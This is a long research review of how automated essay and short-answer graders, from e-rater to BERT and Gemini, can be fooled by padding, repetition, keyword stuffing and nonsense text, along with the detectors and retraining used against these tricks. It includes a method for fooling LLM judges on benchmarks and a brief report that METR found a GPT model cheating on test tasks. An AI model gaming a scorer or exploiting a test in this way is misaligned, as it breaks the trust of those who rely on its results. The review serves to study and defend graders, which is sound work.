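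Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as word count, vocabulary and sentence complexity. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the average of the machine marks correlated with 20. This is only a weak reason to suspect that students could raise a machine mark by changing surface features. Averaging several models cancels some random error and so strengthens every correlation, and at Nottingham the machine correlations were stronger for only 14 of the 33 features. The researchers also didn't alter any assignments to test whether the marks would change.

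Other recent studies report much higher agreement. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a Gemini model with structured marking criteria reached a weighted kappa of 0.886 on 1,200 examination answers. The criteria clearly improved agreement, whereas the universities' full rubrics helped none of the three models on the psychology assignments. Questions about Linux commands probably leave less room for judgement than psychology essays do. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, calls agreement "highly context-dependent".

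The same models, given instructions of the same design, were off by an average of 5.2 points at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of good and bad work at the two universities explained only about an eighth of that gap. An agreement figure measured on one group of honest students may therefore not hold for another, and it is even less likely to hold for students who are trying to deceive the grader.

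### Why high agreement says little about gaming

The following example is an illustration with chosen numbers. A grader marks answers as correct or incorrect. It gets 5% of honest answers wrong, and it accepts 60% of trick answers, all of which deserve to fail. If p is the share of trick answers, the overall error rate is

5% × (1 − p) + 60% × p = 5% + 55% × p

| Share of trick answers | Overall error rate |
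|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 44% | 29.2% |

The grader is equally fragile in every row. The 60% comes from an experiment with constructed trick answers and the 44% comes from a real course, so the two figures combined don't describe any actual class.

An agreement study would be very unlikely to detect the problem if only 0.1% of answers were tricks. A random sample of 608 answers, the size of the British test set, would have a 54% chance of containing none. Even if it did contain one, random variation alone moves an error rate measured on 608 answers by almost a percentage point in either direction, far more than the 0.06 points that the tricks add.

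A benchmark can also lead a school to choose the wrong grader. Suppose a competing product gets 7% of honest answers wrong but accepts only 10% of trick answers. It looks worse on the benchmark, with an error rate of 7.0% against the first grader's 5.1%. In the class with 44% trick answers, it would misgrade 8.3% of answers, while the first grader would misgrade 29.2%. The competing product becomes the better choice once about 4% of answers are tricks.

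Errors on honest answers can raise or lower a student's mark, but errors on trick answers always favour the students who use tricks. At 44%, errors on trick answers make up nine tenths of all errors.

A developer could avoid most of this by reporting one error rate for honest answers and another for trick answers. A separate sample of 100 trick answers would be enough to estimate the 60% to within about 10 percentage points, if those answers resemble the tricks students really use.

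### From a benchmark to a classroom

The share of trick answers depends on why people write and what consequences they face. The table compares a benchmark with three common uses of a grader. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual courses and examinations vary.

| | Benchmark | Ungraded practice | Homework | High-stakes examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for writing | To satisfy a human marker, before the study | To improve | To earn marks and to learn | To win a place, a job or residence |
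| Tries | One | As many as the student likes | One to many | One per sitting, with retakes |
| Score visible to the writer | No score from the grader | At once | At once or after the deadline | Days or weeks later |
| Shared tips about the grader | None | Few | Within the class | Forums and preparation companies |
| Gain from one success | None | None | Small, but repeatable | Large |
| Penalty if caught | None | None | Up to the teacher | A cancelled score or worse |
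| Appeals | None | None | To the teacher | By a formal procedure |
| Change over time | None | Little | Over a term | Over many sittings |

The ASAP pupils and the British undergraduates wrote for human markers, so they had no reason to try to trick a program. But students do not always write differently when they know a program may mark their work. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) used six language models to grade written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, with 119 students and 36 questions. The students knew that a model might grade them, and most of those who answered a survey at the end said they had kept their usual style.

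Students in the Ljubljana course had little opportunity to experiment, because the models graded each answer once, after the deadline, and students never saw the instructions. Poličar and colleagues contrast this with a course on generative AI, in which Chiang and colleagues let students see the grading instructions and test their answers on the model up to 80 times per assignment. A trick that works on one try in 20 would look minor in an agreement study, which averages over all answers, but a student needs it to work only once. If the tries are independent and the best score counts, a student has a 40% chance of success with 10 tries and a 98% chance with 80.

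When scores are visible, a trick can also spread through a class. Silveira and colleagues assume a grader that does not change after it goes into use, while the students keep learning about it. Suppose 1% of a class know a trick in the first week and the number doubles every week. By the sixth week, 32% know it. If they all use it, the error rate of the grader in the illustration rises from just under 6% to about 23%. If the developer repeated the original agreement study that week, on the original answers, the result would be as good as before.

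Penalties discourage deception if somebody might notice the trick. In Ljubljana, each answer went at random to one of eight graders, six of them language models and two of them groups that relied on human teaching assistants. A human therefore had a 25% chance of marking any given answer. If a student had used a trick in five answers, the chance that an assistant marked at least one of them would have been 76%. Poličar and colleagues saw no hidden instructions to the models all term, although they had not explicitly forbidden them, and they suggest that the prospect of a human reader may have deterred students. The result therefore does not show what would happen in a course where no human reads the answers.

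The random assignment also helps to detect tricks. The assistants marked 670 answers from the course itself, and most of the models agreed with them on 85% to 90% of the marking criteria. The students knew how the course worked, so a popular trick would probably have made the models and the assistants disagree. A benchmark from an earlier year could not have revealed such a trick. The Ljubljana team also used these answers to refine the rubrics, so the agreement figures may be somewhat inflated.

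Appeals are a weak check on deception because students have no reason to appeal against a mark that is too high. Any participant in the Ljubljana course could ask for a human to review a grade, but most of the models graded hard questions more generously than the assistants did, and Poličar and colleagues expected "little student pushback" given the general direction of the errors. Appeals protect honest students whose marks are too low, which is a good reason to allow them, but a low rate of appeals is poor evidence that a grader is robust.

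In ungraded practice, a student who fools the grader gains nothing and loses some useful feedback, so a fragile grader does little harm. But if the same grader also marks an examination, students can use the unlimited tries and immediate scores in practice to perfect a trick without risk before using it in the exam. A school that uses a fragile grader for practice should mark the examination some other way.

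Fooling the grader on one piece of homework gains a student little, but a student who discovers a trick in the second week can use it again every week until the end of term. Teachers can at least watch the answers change and adjust the marking, and they know their students well enough to be surprised by a sudden improvement. A high-stakes examination gives each candidate few tries and little feedback, but one success may be worth months of effort, and there is a market for tricks that work on any question. Candidates have every reason to keep a working trick from the examiners, so a testing organisation could easily go on publishing good agreement figures for some time after the trick has spread.

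### Benchmarks when rank matters

Benchmarks are free of gaming only as long as nobody gains from the result. The pupils who wrote the ASAP essays had no stake in the competition, but the developers did, which is one reason to keep the test scores hidden. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined tests in which one language model judges the answers of others. They built a "null model" that ignores the question and always returns the same text, designed to mislead the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, this text achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. They designed it without using the benchmark's questions, so the same kind of trick would suit an examination candidate who has not seen the questions in advance.

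An AI system can also exploit the scoring while it takes a test. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. Counting a cheated task as a success partly measures skill at exploiting the test, while counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. A teacher who gives a padded essay a zero has a similar problem, because the zero does not reflect how well the student can write.

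## Experiments in which people tried to fool a grader

Agreement studies on honest answers cannot show how a grader scores dishonest ones, so a few researchers have asked people to try to fool a grader. In 1995, Ellis Page and Nancy Petersen listed the "defensive objection" to machine scoring, which is that a grader may work only when everyone writes in good faith, because playful or hostile students can write bad essays that it fails to detect. When Attali and Burstein reviewed the field in 2006, they knew of only one published study that had tested this directly, and it came from ETS itself.

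### The e-rater challenge

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. They summarize the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). The 27 participants included undergraduates, graduate students, professors of linguistics and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. ETS described e-rater's general approach, its specific techniques and the cue words it looked for, giving participants far more information than most students have about a grader.

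Each writer received two GRE questions. For each, they were asked to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain why they expected each result. Not everyone wrote all four, and the researchers collected 63 essays. E-rater and two trained readers then scored them from 1 to 6. The readers knew the study's general aim but not what each writer had intended. The researchers compared e-rater's score with the readers' average.

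| Essays written to score | Number | Misscored as predicted | By 1 point or more | By 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| Too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The writers made no prediction for the other nine essays.

The last column is better evidence than the study's usual headline of 26 successes out of 30. Six of those successes were by half a point, which can happen simply because the two readers disagreed by one. A one-point gap can also arise without any trick, because e-rater at the time gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did. An honest but terrible essay that deserved a 1 might well have got a 2, and the study had no such essays for comparison. A gap of two or more points is harder to explain without a trick, and more than a quarter of the attempts to inflate a score achieved one.

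The agreement figures also have a baseline, because the same researchers had compared e-rater with human readers on ordinary essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students.

| | Ordinary essays | Challenge essays |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers within a point of each other | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater within a point of a reader | 93% | 65% |
| Correlation between two readers | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.82 |

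On the challenge essays, e-rater's scores correlated with those of the two readers at only 0.42 and 0.37. The two readers still ranked the essays in much the same order, so the essays weren't just unusually hard to judge.

The tricks that worked best were crude. Some writers repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated a single paragraph, each time rewording its first sentence, swapping a few key words and reordering the rest. Repetition takes almost no effort on a computer, so it belongs at the low-effort end of the fragility curve. Other writers rambled, argued badly or missed the point while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The American association of English teachers, which opposes machine scoring, mentions essays that reused key phrases from the question and merely agreed with it instead of analysing it as the task required (NCTE, 2013). Some of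 these got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the human readers.

Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored too low. No student would try to get a low score, but an honest student with a subtle style might lose marks in the same way. Getting e-rater to score an essay too low was probably harder than getting it to score one too high, because the essay had to be one that readers would think was good. To get a score that was too high, a writer only had to add the features e-rater counted, however bad the essay was otherwise.

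ETS has changed e-rater a good deal since then. The first version drew on more than 60 features, and the version that Attali and Burstein described in 2006 replaced them with a much smaller set. ETS also added filters for essays that share little vocabulary with the question or keep repeating the same words. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, later versions send essays with the kind of repetition that won the challenge to human readers without scoring them. The 2001 scores therefore don't show how well the current program works. The original report warned about using e-rater as the only scorer in a high-stakes test, and ETS used it alongside human readers when it introduced the program for GRE essays in 2008.

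### Nonsense that scored a 6

In 2014 Les Perelman, the critic of the 2012 essay-prize study, used a program called BABEL to write essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes how he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. The user types in one to three keywords, and BABEL returns a meaningless essay of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences, with transitions in the usual places. The team designed it largely around the features that Attali and Burstein had published.

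Perelman reports that BABEL essays got high scores from all four graders the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric, and a grader that MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson, which owns another well-known grader, had refused a request for access in 2012 because Perelman wanted to show that it didn't work. Outsiders can test only the graders whose owners give them permission or sell access to the public.

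His detailed results are for e-rater, which he tested through ETS's paid practice website for the GRE. The site accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, so he made long ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. He submitted 19 pairs, each with one essay that argued for a position and one that analysed somebody else's argument. The pairs' scores ranged from two 4s to two 6s, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6. If a human reader would have given this nonsense a 1, e-rater scored it three to five points too high, and five is the largest error possible on the scale.

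Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman takes this as evidence that length affects e-rater's scores. It probably did, but the figure alone isn't enough to show this, because the article doesn't report how many essays of that length scored lower. If nearly all 38 essays were that long, most of the 6s would have gone to long essays even if length had no effect.

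Perelman concludes that meaning is irrelevant to e-rater, that the program rewards the inflated prose that style guides warn against, and that no program of this kind should score high-stakes writing tests. He does not object to computers as aids to revision. He also helped persuade Australia's education ministers to postpone machine scoring of the national writing tests indefinitely.

The experiment strongly supports the claim about meaning, because an essay that means nothing cannot have earned its score through its argument. It gives less support to Perelman's claim that a student could get the same result by memorising the right ingredients. GRE candidates had 30 minutes for each essay, so reproducing a 999-word BABEL essay would mean typing 33 words a minute from memory without a break. Perelman himself says that no student could use BABEL in an examination. At home, a student could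 paste in the output in seconds, but a teacher would spot it at a glance.

A student is more likely to take an ordinary essay and add padding and a memorised list of rare words. An earlier ETS experiment with machine-altered essays replaced up to 5% of the words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman reasonably objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but BABEL's essays are at the opposite extreme, full of rare words and as long as two essays. Tests between these extremes would be more useful, because a student might actually write such an essay.

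### The detector and its false alarms

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), ETS's reply to Perelman, began by repeating his test on a much larger scale. The researchers generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks: two from a graduate-school test, one from a test for future teachers and two from a test of English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and raised no warning about any of them. The 2016 version, which had new measures of grammaticality and coherence, gave many more 3s on three of the tasks but hardly changed its scores on the other two. The researchers called these scores "much higher than deserved".

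ETS's own data thus confirmed Perelman's central finding, but Cahill and colleagues corrected one detail. Because BABEL did equally well on both GRE tasks, Perelman had inferred that e-rater scored them in the same way. Cahill and colleagues explain that each task has its own scoring model, and BABEL's nonsense did well under all of them.

The detector uses the same features that e-rater computes for scoring, such as error rates, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary. These features earned BABEL its high scores, but they can also expose it because the detector combines them differently. E-rater adds up weighted features, so if rarer words raise the score, still rarer words raise it more. The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each essay, and it can learn that vocabulary beyond a certain level of rarity is a sign of BABEL. The vocabulary-rarity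 values of BABEL essays and honest essays had practically no overlap in any of the five tasks.

Cahill and colleagues compared the BABEL essays with honest essays that e-rater had scored similarly, so the detector could not succeed just by picking out high-scoring work. They trained it on 80% of the essays, and it correctly classified all of the rest, which consisted of 21,851 from BABEL and 19,409 from real candidates.

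False alarms were rare too. The detector flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, but that is the count for a single task, in which candidates compared two sources.) Human readers had rejected 58 of the 90 as impossible to score, given 31 a score of 1, and given the remaining one a 2. Some may not have been false alarms. In one example from the paper, the candidate refers to the "perusing" section where one would expect the reading section. Somebody seems to have replaced ordinary words with rarer synonyms, which could well have been an attempt to trick the grader or disguise copying.

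In a high-stakes examination, a flagged essay goes to another human reader, so a false alarm takes ETS a few minutes to resolve and does not harm the candidate. Cahill and colleagues suggest that a practice site with no human readers could give a flagged essay a score of 0 instead. A false alarm would then be much worse for the candidate, even if it affected only a practice score.

The perfect test result shows only that the detector recognises BABEL essays, because the test essays came from the same generator as the training essays and answered the same 100 questions. The researchers claimed no more than this. They expected essays with a little nonsense among reasonable text to be harder to detect, but did not test any.

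Perelman argues that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no candidate would hand in a BABEL essay. He expects it to miss students who use BABEL's methods in moderation. He also points out that the 2016 version of the grader still gave the nonsense essays moderate to high scores, and gave almost all of them 5s on the task with two sources. The detector stops those scores from counting but doesn't change the scoring formula.

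ETS's detector has some protection against evasion because it depends on the same features as the score. A student who uses fewer rare words to avoid a flag also loses the points those words would have earned. But this protection is limited, because the honest essays in the comparison scored similarly to BABEL's without resembling them. Nonsense with an ordinary vocabulary might therefore score well and escape detection, though neither side tried to write any.

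Cahill and colleagues tried a more general approach, which measures whether the words in an essay belong together. A language program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The measure is the average similarity between all pairs of words in the essay, excluding the most common words. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096. On four of the tasks, honest essays averaged between 0.114 and 0.135, and the two groups barely overlapped. But on the task with two sources, where the nonsense scored highest, honest essays averaged only 0.103 and many fell within BABEL's range. A cut-off strict enough to flag the nonsense on that task would also have flagged many honest candidates.

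In 2018 ETS was building the BABEL detector into a new version of e-rater. That version should therefore flag a BABEL essay that got a 6 in 2014, but this isn't evidence that other graders would flag it or that the detector would catch less extreme nonsense.

### Students with free access to a grader

Perelman's team and most of the ETS volunteers knew a lot about writing or computers, so ordinary students might not have found the same tricks. In 2020, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing tested this in *Fooling it* with the 24 students of a course on educational technologies at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The students had little experience with language technology. They tried to fool a short-answer grader, a fine-tuned BERT model based on a published design that had reportedly outperformed individual human graders.

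The students had a week to submit as many answers as they liked through a web page, which showed whether the grader marked each answer correct, incorrect or contradictory (meaning the opposite of the right answer). All they knew about the grader was that it used BERT. They concentrated on three school science questions that had been part of its training, which should have given it an advantage. Students could earn bonus points in the final exam by reporting their five most interesting examples and commenting on the grader's performance, and fourteen did so.

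The class submitted 620 answers. The researchers excluded one because it tried to run code on their server, which they had not expected. Students who want a better mark may not limit themselves to the attacks a researcher has in mind. The results for the other 619 answers follow.

| True label | Graded correct | Graded incorrect | Graded contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (262) | 130 | 129 | 3 |
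| Incorrect (328) | 44 | 273 | 11 |
| Contradictory (29) | 10 | 19 | 0 |

The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%. Filighera and colleagues regard this rate as a lower bound, because students typically stopped submitting wrong answers once they had found a method that worked. The rate also includes their failed attempts before that point. A student who fails ten times and then finds a reliable trick has a 9% success rate in the experiment, but could have a rate close to 100% in the next exam.

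The paper gives totals, not the number of tries each student needed. If all 24 took part, they made an average of about 26 tries each. At an acceptance rate of 13.4%, five independent tries would give a student a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and real students could do better because they learn from each result.

Six of the 14 students who commented noticed that the grader accepted answers containing the right keywords, whether or not the sentence made sense. One accepted answer to a question about roots and water put the expected words into an absurd statement about a film character. Three students noticed that reversing the meaning often made no difference. For example, the grader accepted an answer saying that the plant needs no water, although the right answer was that the root grows first to take up water. Four complained that tiny changes could alter the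 result, and in one case adding two irrelevant words at the start got a rejected answer accepted. Only one of the 14 thought the grader worked well enough.

Some of these methods would be more useful in an exam than others. To use keywords, a student has to know or guess which words the grader expects, so the trick mostly helps students who know part of the answer get full marks. A meaningless addition that worked on any answer would be far more dangerous. The students found one that worked on one answer, but the study did not test it on others.

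The most common complaint, from eight students, was that the grader rejected correct answers. It accepted only half of the 262 correct answers in the table. The students were looking for answers it would get wrong, so this figure doesn't measure its normal accuracy. Still, if correct answers often fail, even a student who knows the material has a reason to write a string of keywords instead of a proper sentence.

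Filighera and colleagues call for a larger study with more varied students and advise against using such graders in high-stakes tests until researchers have improved them. They tested a BERT model from 2020, so the 13.4% is not evidence about the general language models that many teachers would use as graders today.

### What invited cheats can reveal

The three experiments gave people quite different advantages.

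| | E-rater challenge | BABEL | Darmstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tried | 27 invited writers | A critic and three undergraduates | 24 students on one course |
| Knowledge of the grader | A description from ETS | A published list of features | The type of model |
| Feedback along the way | None before submission | Scores from a practice site | A result for every answer |
| Reason to try | A researcher's invitation | To expose a weakness | Bonus points |
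| Penalty for cheating | None | None | None |

The ETS volunteers could not test their grader, but they had a good description of it. The Darmstadt students knew almost nothing about theirs but could test it as often as they liked. Both groups succeeded, so a school probably needs both to keep its grader's workings secret and to limit how often students can test it.

Each success shows that people with certain knowledge and resources can find a trick that fools the grader, so the grader is at least that fragile. Failures are much weaker evidence that a grader is robust, because even if 27 people fail to fool it, the 28th may succeed.

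The participants were far from typical. This is a smaller problem for studies of whether a trick can be found than for studies of how many people would look for one, because students share the tricks they find.

These experiments can help estimate how many marks a trick adds, but they provide almost no evidence about what share of a class would use it, because nobody risked a failed course or a cancelled score. The rewards were also different. Students in Darmstadt earned bonus points by reporting the grader's mistakes to the people who ran it, whereas in a course where the grader's marks count, a student who finds a mistake does better by using it and telling only friends. Even with the bonus and no penalty, ten of the 24 Darmstadt students handed in no report, although some of them may have submitted answers anonymously.

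## Experiments with constructed trick answers against trained scorers

The people who tried to fool e-rater and the Darmstadt grader wrote their trick answers one at a time, so they produced few. A program can produce thousands, covering every question in a test. Researchers either transform real answers, for example by repeating each one, or invent answers that deserve no credit, such as strings of random letters. They then submit these answers to a grader and measure how much undeserved credit it gives. Samant and colleagues list duplicated text, gibberish and added topic words among the common techniques.

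Researchers can transform answers students have already written to measure how many points a trick adds, or invent answers to measure how many points a student with nothing to say can get.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Higgins and Heilman (2014), researchers at ETS, developed a way to measure how vulnerable automatic graders are to gaming. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, they simulated gaming by repeating short answers and by adding words from the question or general academic vocabulary. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) note in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* that publicly available graders from the 2012 short-answer competition were vulnerable to these tricks. In their patent, Higgins and colleagues call the average rise in scores after a trick its "score lift".

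Finding the combination of tricks with the largest lift can take many tests. For example, researchers might repeat an answer two or three times, or add five or ten words from the question. These four tricks give eight possibilities to test, four single tricks and four pairs, and the number grows quickly as researchers add more. The patent suggests shortcuts such as a greedy search, which starts with the best single trick and keeps adding whichever one raises the scores most. Developers can then adjust the grader to recognise the tricks that worked and lower the scores of live answers that contain them.

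An average can hide a trick that works only occasionally. Suppose a trick raises two essays out of ten by 2 points each and lowers the other eight by half a point. The score lift is zero, but a student who can see the score before handing in a final version would keep the change only when it helped. The attack success rate, which is the share of altered answers that score higher than their originals, is therefore also useful. Invented answers have no originals, so researchers report the share that receives credit.

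These figures mean little unless the altered answers really are worse. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) set two conditions for their trick essays: a human reader should score the altered essay lower than the original, and should be able to tell the two apart. Most research on fooling neural networks instead looks for alterations that people don't notice, but a student has little need to hide a trick if no person will read the essay.

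### Shuffled words and unrelated sentences

Ding and colleagues used 25 methods to invent 25,000 answers to the ten questions from the short-answer competition. The answers ranged from random letters to shuffled correct answers and text from GPT-2, an early language model. They tested these answers on two trained scorers, a neural network and a traditional program that looked for particular sequences of letters and words. The neural network agreed better with human scores on real answers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67, but it gave at least partial credit to 47% of the invented answers on average, compared with 23% for the traditional program.

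The graders gave credit to up to 60% of the shuffled answers. This shows that word order had little effect on their scores, but it is weaker evidence that students could game the graders. The researchers made these answers by shuffling correct ones, so a student would need to know all the right words and could just as easily write them in order.

Random strings of letters are more worrying because they require no knowledge. Each grader accepted more than 90% of them on one question. The traditional program had learned that letter pairs such as "kg" appear in correct answers to that question. Short sequences of letters help a grader recognise misspelt words, but a random string is likely to contain some of the rewarded pairs by chance.

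Singla and colleagues tested five trained scorers, from a feature-based program to one built on BERT, on real essays from the 2012 essay competition. They added unrelated material such as song lyrics, speeches and false statements, deleted or shuffled sentences, or damaged the grammar, changing up to a quarter of each essay. Human readers took about 30% off the scores for the eight kinds of alteration they saw, and 92% of them scored essays with added song lyrics lower than the originals. The trained scorers were much less consistent, and across all the tests they gave an average of 32% of the altered essays higher scores than the originals.

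Singla and colleagues call this problem overstability, meaning that a grader gives nearly the same score to an answer after it has become clearly worse. They conclude that unrelated content raises scores on average, but the five graders differed considerably. The feature-based program raised the scores of about 80% of the altered essays, usually slightly. One neural network raised only 9% and lowered most of the others by about a quarter of the scale, which is close to what the human readers did. However, it still gave mid-range scores to BABEL's nonsense.

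Another neural network raised the scores of about half the altered essays and lowered the rest, by nearly a quarter of the scale in each direction. The average change was close to zero, but this network may be the easiest to exploit for a student who can try several alterations and see the score each time.

Part of the effect came from length. When the researchers added text at the start of an essay and let the essay grow, the share of essays that scored higher was 12 percentage points larger than when they kept the length constant. The difference was 7 points for text added at the end and about 2 points for text added in the middle.

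Overstability helps a student mainly when it saves work. A student gains nothing by adding song lyrics to an essay that gets a 4 with or without them. But on three of the five graders, more than half of the essays scored higher after the researchers removed sentences from the end, so a student could probably have skipped the conclusion.

The opposite fault is oversensitivity, where a change that hardly affects the quality of an answer shifts its score a lot. Silveira and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anna Filighera, the first author of the Darmstadt study, and three others added adjectives and adverbs to incorrect short answers. Neural graders then marked between 8% and 22% of them as correct. Readers found the altered answers neither suspicious nor natural. A teacher glancing through a pile of answers would be more likely to notice song lyrics than a few extra adjectives.

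### A simulated class

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tricks themselves. Silveira and colleagues instead based theirs on the guesses of simulated students who see only their final scores. They derived these guesses from the largest weights in their regression on human-scored essays from the Brazilian university entrance exam.

The exam has five criteria, each worth up to 200 points. Adverbs and adjectives ranked near the top on four criteria, and on the fifth they counted towards the top feature, the proportion of content words. Three criteria had the same leading features in the same order, even though they are supposed to assess different qualities. The researchers assumed students would conclude that adverbs and adjectives earn marks and would simply use more of them, although the regression rewarded their proportion in the text.

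The researchers wrote three texts for adverbs, three for adjectives and three for both. The first text in each group was a bare list of words. The second repeated the list in four paragraphs, so that it looked more like an essay. The third repeated one memorised sentence ten times in each of four paragraphs. These nine texts did worst on the criterion for the conclusion, often scoring zero, so the researchers added a tenth text made of a stock conclusion that would fit almost any social problem, copied into seven paragraphs.

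The researchers submitted the texts to the regression itself, a BERT model and Phi-3, a larger open model from Microsoft that they had also trained on scored essays. They added Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, as a language-model grader. None of the texts answers an exam question, so a competent reader would give each one 0. The table shows the totals out of 1,000.

| Text | Regression | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
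|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of adverbs | 800 | 360 | 80 | 560 |
| List of adjectives | 800 | 360 | 240 | 640 |
| List of both | 800 | 400 | 160 | 520 |
| Adverb list in four paragraphs | 800 | 440 | 400 | 400 |
| Adjective list in four paragraphs | 800 | 440 | 440 | 400 |
| Combined list in four paragraphs | 800 | 480 | 400 | 280 |
| Repeated sentence with adverbs | 1,000 | 640 | 320 | 160 |
| Repeated sentence with adjectives | 920 | 640 | 240 | 0 |
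| Repeated sentence with both | 1,000 | 680 | 240 | 40 |
| Repeated stock conclusion | 800 | 800 | 560 | 160 |

With a pass mark of 600, BERT passed four of the ten worthless texts, Gemini passed one and Phi-3 passed none. BERT gave the stock conclusion 800, which was realistically its maximum. Its training essays included few perfect scores, so it rarely, if ever, awarded more than 160 points on any criterion. Phi-3 gave the same text 560, one 40-point step below the pass mark.

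Repetition raised BERT's scores and lowered Gemini's. When the researchers gave Gemini only the first paragraph of the stock conclusion, the score rose from 160 to 440. Gemini gave its highest score to a list of a dozen adjectives. Students who had learned to repeat sentences for a grader like BERT would therefore do badly if their school switched to one like Gemini.

The researchers wrote only one text for each trick, so the effect of the trick is hard to separate from the effect of the wording. For example, Gemini gave 560 to the list of adverbs, 640 to the list of adjectives and 520 to the two lists together. Adjectives may work better than adverbs, or those particular adjectives may have happened to score well.

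None of the four graders was very accurate on honest essays either. Their kappas on the separate criteria ranged from 0.22 to 0.61, and Gemini's were all between 0.35 and 0.41. A poor grader that scores most essays near the middle of the scale would give a list of words about 500 points even if adjectives didn't raise its scores. This probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's results, since Gemini gave two of the repeated texts 0 and 40. Still, repeating the experiment on graders that a school might reasonably choose would be useful.

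### Submitting the same essay twice

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) measured how much a trick adds to the score of an honest essay, which Silveira and colleagues didn't test. The two ETS researchers used a much more accurate grader. They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American school students and tested it on another 10,356. Its scores agreed with human scores at a kappa of 0.87.

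Repeating the whole essay once raised its score by 0.93 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Repeating it twice raised the score by 1.28 points. The gain depended on how good the essay was to begin with.

| Human score of the original | Average gain with two copies | Average gain with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.33 |
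| 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point. With three copies, about half gained one point and another 40% gained two. The trick rarely lowered a score, so a student could safely use it without any feedback. It also takes only a few seconds and works on any question. Repeating paragraphs was among the most effective tricks against e-rater in 2001, and the newer model was still vulnerable to it.

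Other tricks failed. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the average score by 0.09, and adding a vague paragraph in elaborate language lowered it by 0.05. Ravindran and Choi infer that the grader scores words in context and discounts those that don't belong. That may be right, but the paragraph was only 26 words long, while copying an essay adds hundreds. A fairer comparison would add the same number of words each time. In the Brazilian experiment, the texts that BERT scored highly repeated stock sentences many times.

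The DeBERTa grader was also overstable. Shuffling an essay's paragraphs hardly changed its score (−0.06), while shuffling its individual words lowered it by 2.10 points. The score apparently depended on whether the sentences were readable, but little on whether they formed an argument.

Ravindran and Choi point out that a simple check for repeated text would catch this trick, and they suggest adjusting scores for length or training the grader on trick essays. They tested no defences, so it is unclear how much these would reduce the gain from copying.

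### Why good-faith training leaves a gap

Trained scorers learn from answers by people who were trying to do the task. In those answers, the cues that go with quality seldom appear without it. Take an extreme case in which readers score only an essay's content, C, from 1 to 6, and its length, L, measured on the same scale, always equals C. A grader that computes

score = w_C × C + w_L × L

matches every human score as long as the two weights add up to 1. A grader that considers only content and one that considers only length both get a kappa of 1, even on held-out essays. But suppose a student with a content level of 2 copies the essay until its length reaches 6. The score is then 2 + 4w_L, which could be anything from 2 to 6, and nothing in the training essays determines which.

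In real data the link between length and quality is looser, and some long essays are poor. A grader is therefore more accurate if it relies on content, but it has to estimate content from imperfect cues, and length improves the estimate. Suppose length and one other cue each equal an essay's quality plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as quality does. Either cue alone then correlates with quality at 0.71, while the most accurate combination, which weights the two equally, reaches 0.82.

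A developer who drops length to discourage padding would therefore get a worse result on a benchmark of honest essays. If the developer keeps it, each unit that padding adds to the length cue raises the estimated quality by a third of a unit.

Trick answers can also lie far outside the range of the training data. If good essays contain somewhat more adjectives than bad ones, a linear regression extends that trend in a straight line, even to a text made up only of adjectives. This is probably why Silveira and colleagues' regression gave 800 points to a list of adjectives. A neural network doesn't have to follow a straight line, but if it is trained only on honest essays, it has no examples of how such a list should be scored.

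### Retraining on trick answers

An obvious remedy is to add trick answers to the training data with the scores they deserve. In the example with C and L, adding a single copied essay with a human score of 2 would reduce the weight on length to zero, because no other weights would fit all the scores.

Ding and colleagues compared several defences for their traditional program, and adding 1,000 shuffled answers to the training data worked best overall. The program then rejected most of the invented answers, including many made by methods other than shuffling, and lost little accuracy on real ones.

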